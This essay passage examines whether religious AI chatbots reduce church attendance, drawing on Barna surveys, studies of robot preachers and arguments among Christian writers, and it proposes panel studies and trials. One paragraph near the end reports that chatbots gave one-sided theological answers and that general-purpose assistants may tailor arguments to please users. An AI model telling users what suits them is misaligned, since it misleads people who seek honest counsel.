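Barna, a company that studies American religion, surveyed 1,514 US adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors a month later. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 48% of practising Christians would completely or somewhat trust AI to help them grow spiritually, compared with 12% of pastors. Among all adults, 30% agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's. The figure was 34% among practising Christians and 44% among millennials.

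The question about pastors is a poor measure of trust in AI, because someone who trusts neither pastors nor AI can agree that the two are equally trustworthy. Beliefnet reports that 27% of non-Christians agreed, and some of them presumably think little of pastors. Among practising Christians, 72% worried about AI replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders and 48% trusted AI with their spiritual growth, so at least a fifth must have done both.

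Barna found that 44% of practising Christians use AI often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31% of all adults. Only 16% of pastors use it often, and hardly any use it very often. Most of this use is not religious. About a third of practising Christians had asked AI for spiritual guidance or about the Bible in the past month, fewer than the 48% who said they would trust it. One in three wanted their pastor's guidance on AI, but 12% of pastors felt ready to give it.

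The pattern resembles the audience for religious television, which also consisted largely of committed believers. But this pattern can't show whether AI affects churchgoing, because Barna has usually counted people as practising Christians only if they have been to church in the past month. Someone who gave up church for a chatbot would then drop out of the group, and those who remained would still look both devout and keen on AI. Barna's research partner, Gloo, also has a stake in the subject, since it is developing a Christian language model and works with churches, according to an interview in Christianity Today.

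Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, found a similar pattern in two surveys of about 350 Americans each. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. This seemed to be mainly because religious people ask for more moral advice in general. How often people consulted 13 other nonreligious sources statistically accounted for 81% of the link in the first survey and 66% in the second.

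Zheng and colleagues conclude that AI complements religious and personal sources of advice rather than displacing them. In the second survey, the link between religious practice and asking AI was stronger among people with better access to other advisers. This is evidence against the idea that religious people ask chatbots mainly because they have nobody else. But the pattern did not hold when the researchers used people's own ratings of how religious they were instead of religious practice.

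The data are also compatible with displacement. A woman who asks her sister, her doctor and ChatGPT for advice consults more sources than average, but she may ask her pastor less than she did two years ago. Zheng and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they could not detect such a change, and they acknowledge that they cannot establish cause and effect. They also combined prayer and attendance in a single score, even though a person can pray every day without knowing anyone in a congregation.

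### Robots in two temples

There is little evidence from outside Christianity. Each of Zheng and colleagues' surveys included only four Muslims and four Jews, too few to support a conclusion about either group. The best evidence comes from two Asian temples where robots preached to visitors. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), Jackson, Yam and colleagues tested whether people are less committed to a religion after hearing a machine preach.

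The first study took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar delivers a 25-minute sermon. The researchers surveyed 398 visitors who had heard either Mindar or a human preacher. They paid each visitor 1,000 yen, about $8, and invited them to give some of it to the temple. Of those who had heard the human, 80% gave something, compared with 68% of those who had heard the robot.

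However, the visitors had not been assigned at random, and only 39% of Mindar's listeners believed in God, compared with 62% of the human preacher's. The gap in giving remained after the researchers adjusted for belief and earlier donations, but they could not adjust for the sermons, which also differed.

The second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, fixed both problems. A robot preached on randomly chosen days, and a human preached the same text on the others. Visitors who heard the robot donated about a quarter less of the money they had earned for taking part. They were also less willing to hand out flyers for the temple and slightly less willing to pass on the sermon's message.

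This is stronger evidence, but less strong than the sample of 239 people suggests. The analysis treated every visitor as a separate case, although everyone who came on the same day heard the same preacher. The study lasted two weeks, so the researchers randomised at most 14 days, and a festival or heavy rain on one or two of those days could have affected the comparison.

In the third study, 274 people, mostly Christians, read the same sermon online and imagined hearing it at their place of worship. One of the researchers had written it, but half the participants were told that an AI had. Those participants expected to feel less committed to their church and their faith than the others did, by 1.0 point on a ten-point scale, or about 0.4 standard deviations. They also found the author much less credible.

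Jackson and colleagues think a preacher persuades people partly by making sacrifices for the faith that a machine cannot make, such as fasting or celibacy. If so, believers may be slow to give up a congregation for a chatbot, but a congregation that let AI write its sermons could lose some of its members' commitment. The experiments measured donations and stated intentions, and the researchers say they cannot draw conclusions about participation in rituals or closeness to a religious community.

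The online study predates ChatGPT, and attitudes to AI may have changed since. A robot that recites a sermon to a room is also very different from a chatbot that someone consults privately. In later research, Zheng and colleagues studied who asks chatbots for moral advice, and the Bible Society, a Christian charity, studied the answers chatbots give. Nobody seems to have repeated the temple experiments with a chatbot and tracked the participants' worship afterwards.

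### The argument among believers

Sanders bases his case for Catholic AI largely on need, citing a "severe, global shortage of priests and trained catechists", the people who teach the faith. He argues that without Magisterium AI, most people online would ask a secular chatbot or nobody, rather than a priest. This is convincing for someone who lives hours from the nearest parish, and a chatbot would take nothing away from a congregation in that case. But in Barna's survey the keenest users of AI were practising Christians, most of whom presumably have a pastor they could ask.

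Privacy is another attraction. According to EY, Bible Chat's founders saw a large audience that wanted spiritual support "in a private and accessible format". A teenager who is ashamed of watching pornography might ask a chatbot about it long before he felt able to tell his priest. The chatbot might then persuade him to talk to the priest, or it might relieve his guilt enough that he never does.

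Chatbots can advise Catholics but cannot replace the priest in confession. Jim Morin, a Nebraska priest who refuses to use chatbots, begins his argument in *A Disembodied Gospel* with confession, in which Catholics ordinarily receive forgiveness from a priest in person. Thomas Rausch, a theologian quoted in USA Today's *Confession to a Computer?*, says that church law allows only a priest to hear it. Confession gives Catholics a reason to go to church that chatbots cannot remove, as communion did in the era of religious television. If chatbots reduce churchgoing, the loss should be larger among Protestants.

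Other critics stress the importance of community. An article from the Lausanne Movement, an international evangelical network, argues that a language model is "no substitute for Christian community" and that a maturing Christian should already be under a pastor's oversight and taking part in church life. Marc Barnes, a Catholic writer, goes further and considers Catholic chatbots objectively evil, partly because they offer "fake conversations with non-persons", according to New Polity's *Debate*, a summary of his exchange with Sanders.

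The makers concede much of this. Bible Chat's *Embracing Technology with Faith* tells readers that the app can never replace the relationships they build at church. The Text With Jesus guide warns that AI "does not carry responsibility for your soul". In the Archdiocese of Toronto's *Navigating AI through Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Sanders listed the erosion of real relationships first among the risks of everyday AI use. The two sides largely agree that a chatbot can't supply a congregation's shared duties or notice when someone is missing, but they disagree about whether people who use one will still go to church.

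A congregation could lose some of its pastor's help even if everyone kept attending. Barna notes that people often take questions about scripture or their own struggles to AI before they take them to a pastor. Some may never ask a pastor at all. A man who phones his pastor about a verse on divorce may end up talking about his own marriage. If he asks an app instead, the pastor may not find out that anything is wrong.

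Chatbots might also lead people from one church to another. The Bible Society asked ChatGPT and four Bible chatbots, including Bible Chat, a set of theological questions. The answers often leaned towards American evangelical views without mentioning other interpretations, according to Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots*. Regular users might drift towards churches that teach those views, as Horsfield thought some television viewers did. Religion Unplugged's *New Study Shows Christians Trust AI For Their Spiritual Growth* suggests that general-purpose assistants may instead pick theological arguments to suit users, where a human adviser might challenge them.

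### How to find out whether users stop attending

None of these researchers recorded how often the same people attended services before and after they began using a chatbot. A panel study could do this, but it should start with people who do not yet ask AI about religion, because regular users may have already changed their habits. If a tenth of a 5,000-person panel began asking AI about religion within a year, researchers could compare about 500 new users with the rest.

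The researchers should analyse people with and without a congregation separately, because if chatbots kept some churchgoers at home and led some outsiders to a church, the panel's average attendance might not change. People who attend every week also have little room to attend more, while those who never attend can't attend less. Every three months, the researchers could ask how many services people had attended in person in the past four weeks, how long they had spent helping, and whether anyone had contacted them after an absence. They could also ask whom people had consulted about their last religious question.

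Even with the panel, it would be hard to separate a chatbot's effect on people's faith from changes that were happening anyway. One app store reviewer credits Bible Chat with bringing them back to their faith "after a rough fallout", but they may have been returning already.

A randomised trial of referrals, like the one CBN could have run in Boston, would avoid this problem. Bible Chat could recruit users who have no congregation and offer a random half of them an introduction to a member of one nearby. If 5% of those not offered an introduction were attending monthly after six months, a trial with about 2,200 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7% among those who were offered one. An app with a million daily users could probably recruit that many within weeks. Mosques, synagogues and temples could take part too, with a chatbot suited to each.

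That trial would show whether referrals bring people to a congregation, but not whether the chatbot keeps others away. To test that, researchers could recruit regular churchgoers who do not use a religious chatbot and offer a free subscription to a randomly chosen half. This second trial would need thousands of people to detect a small fall in attendance, because some would ignore the offer and some in the other group would start using a chatbot anyway. Since people often misreport their churchgoing, the researchers should also ask participants for permission to check a sample of the reported attendance with their congregations.
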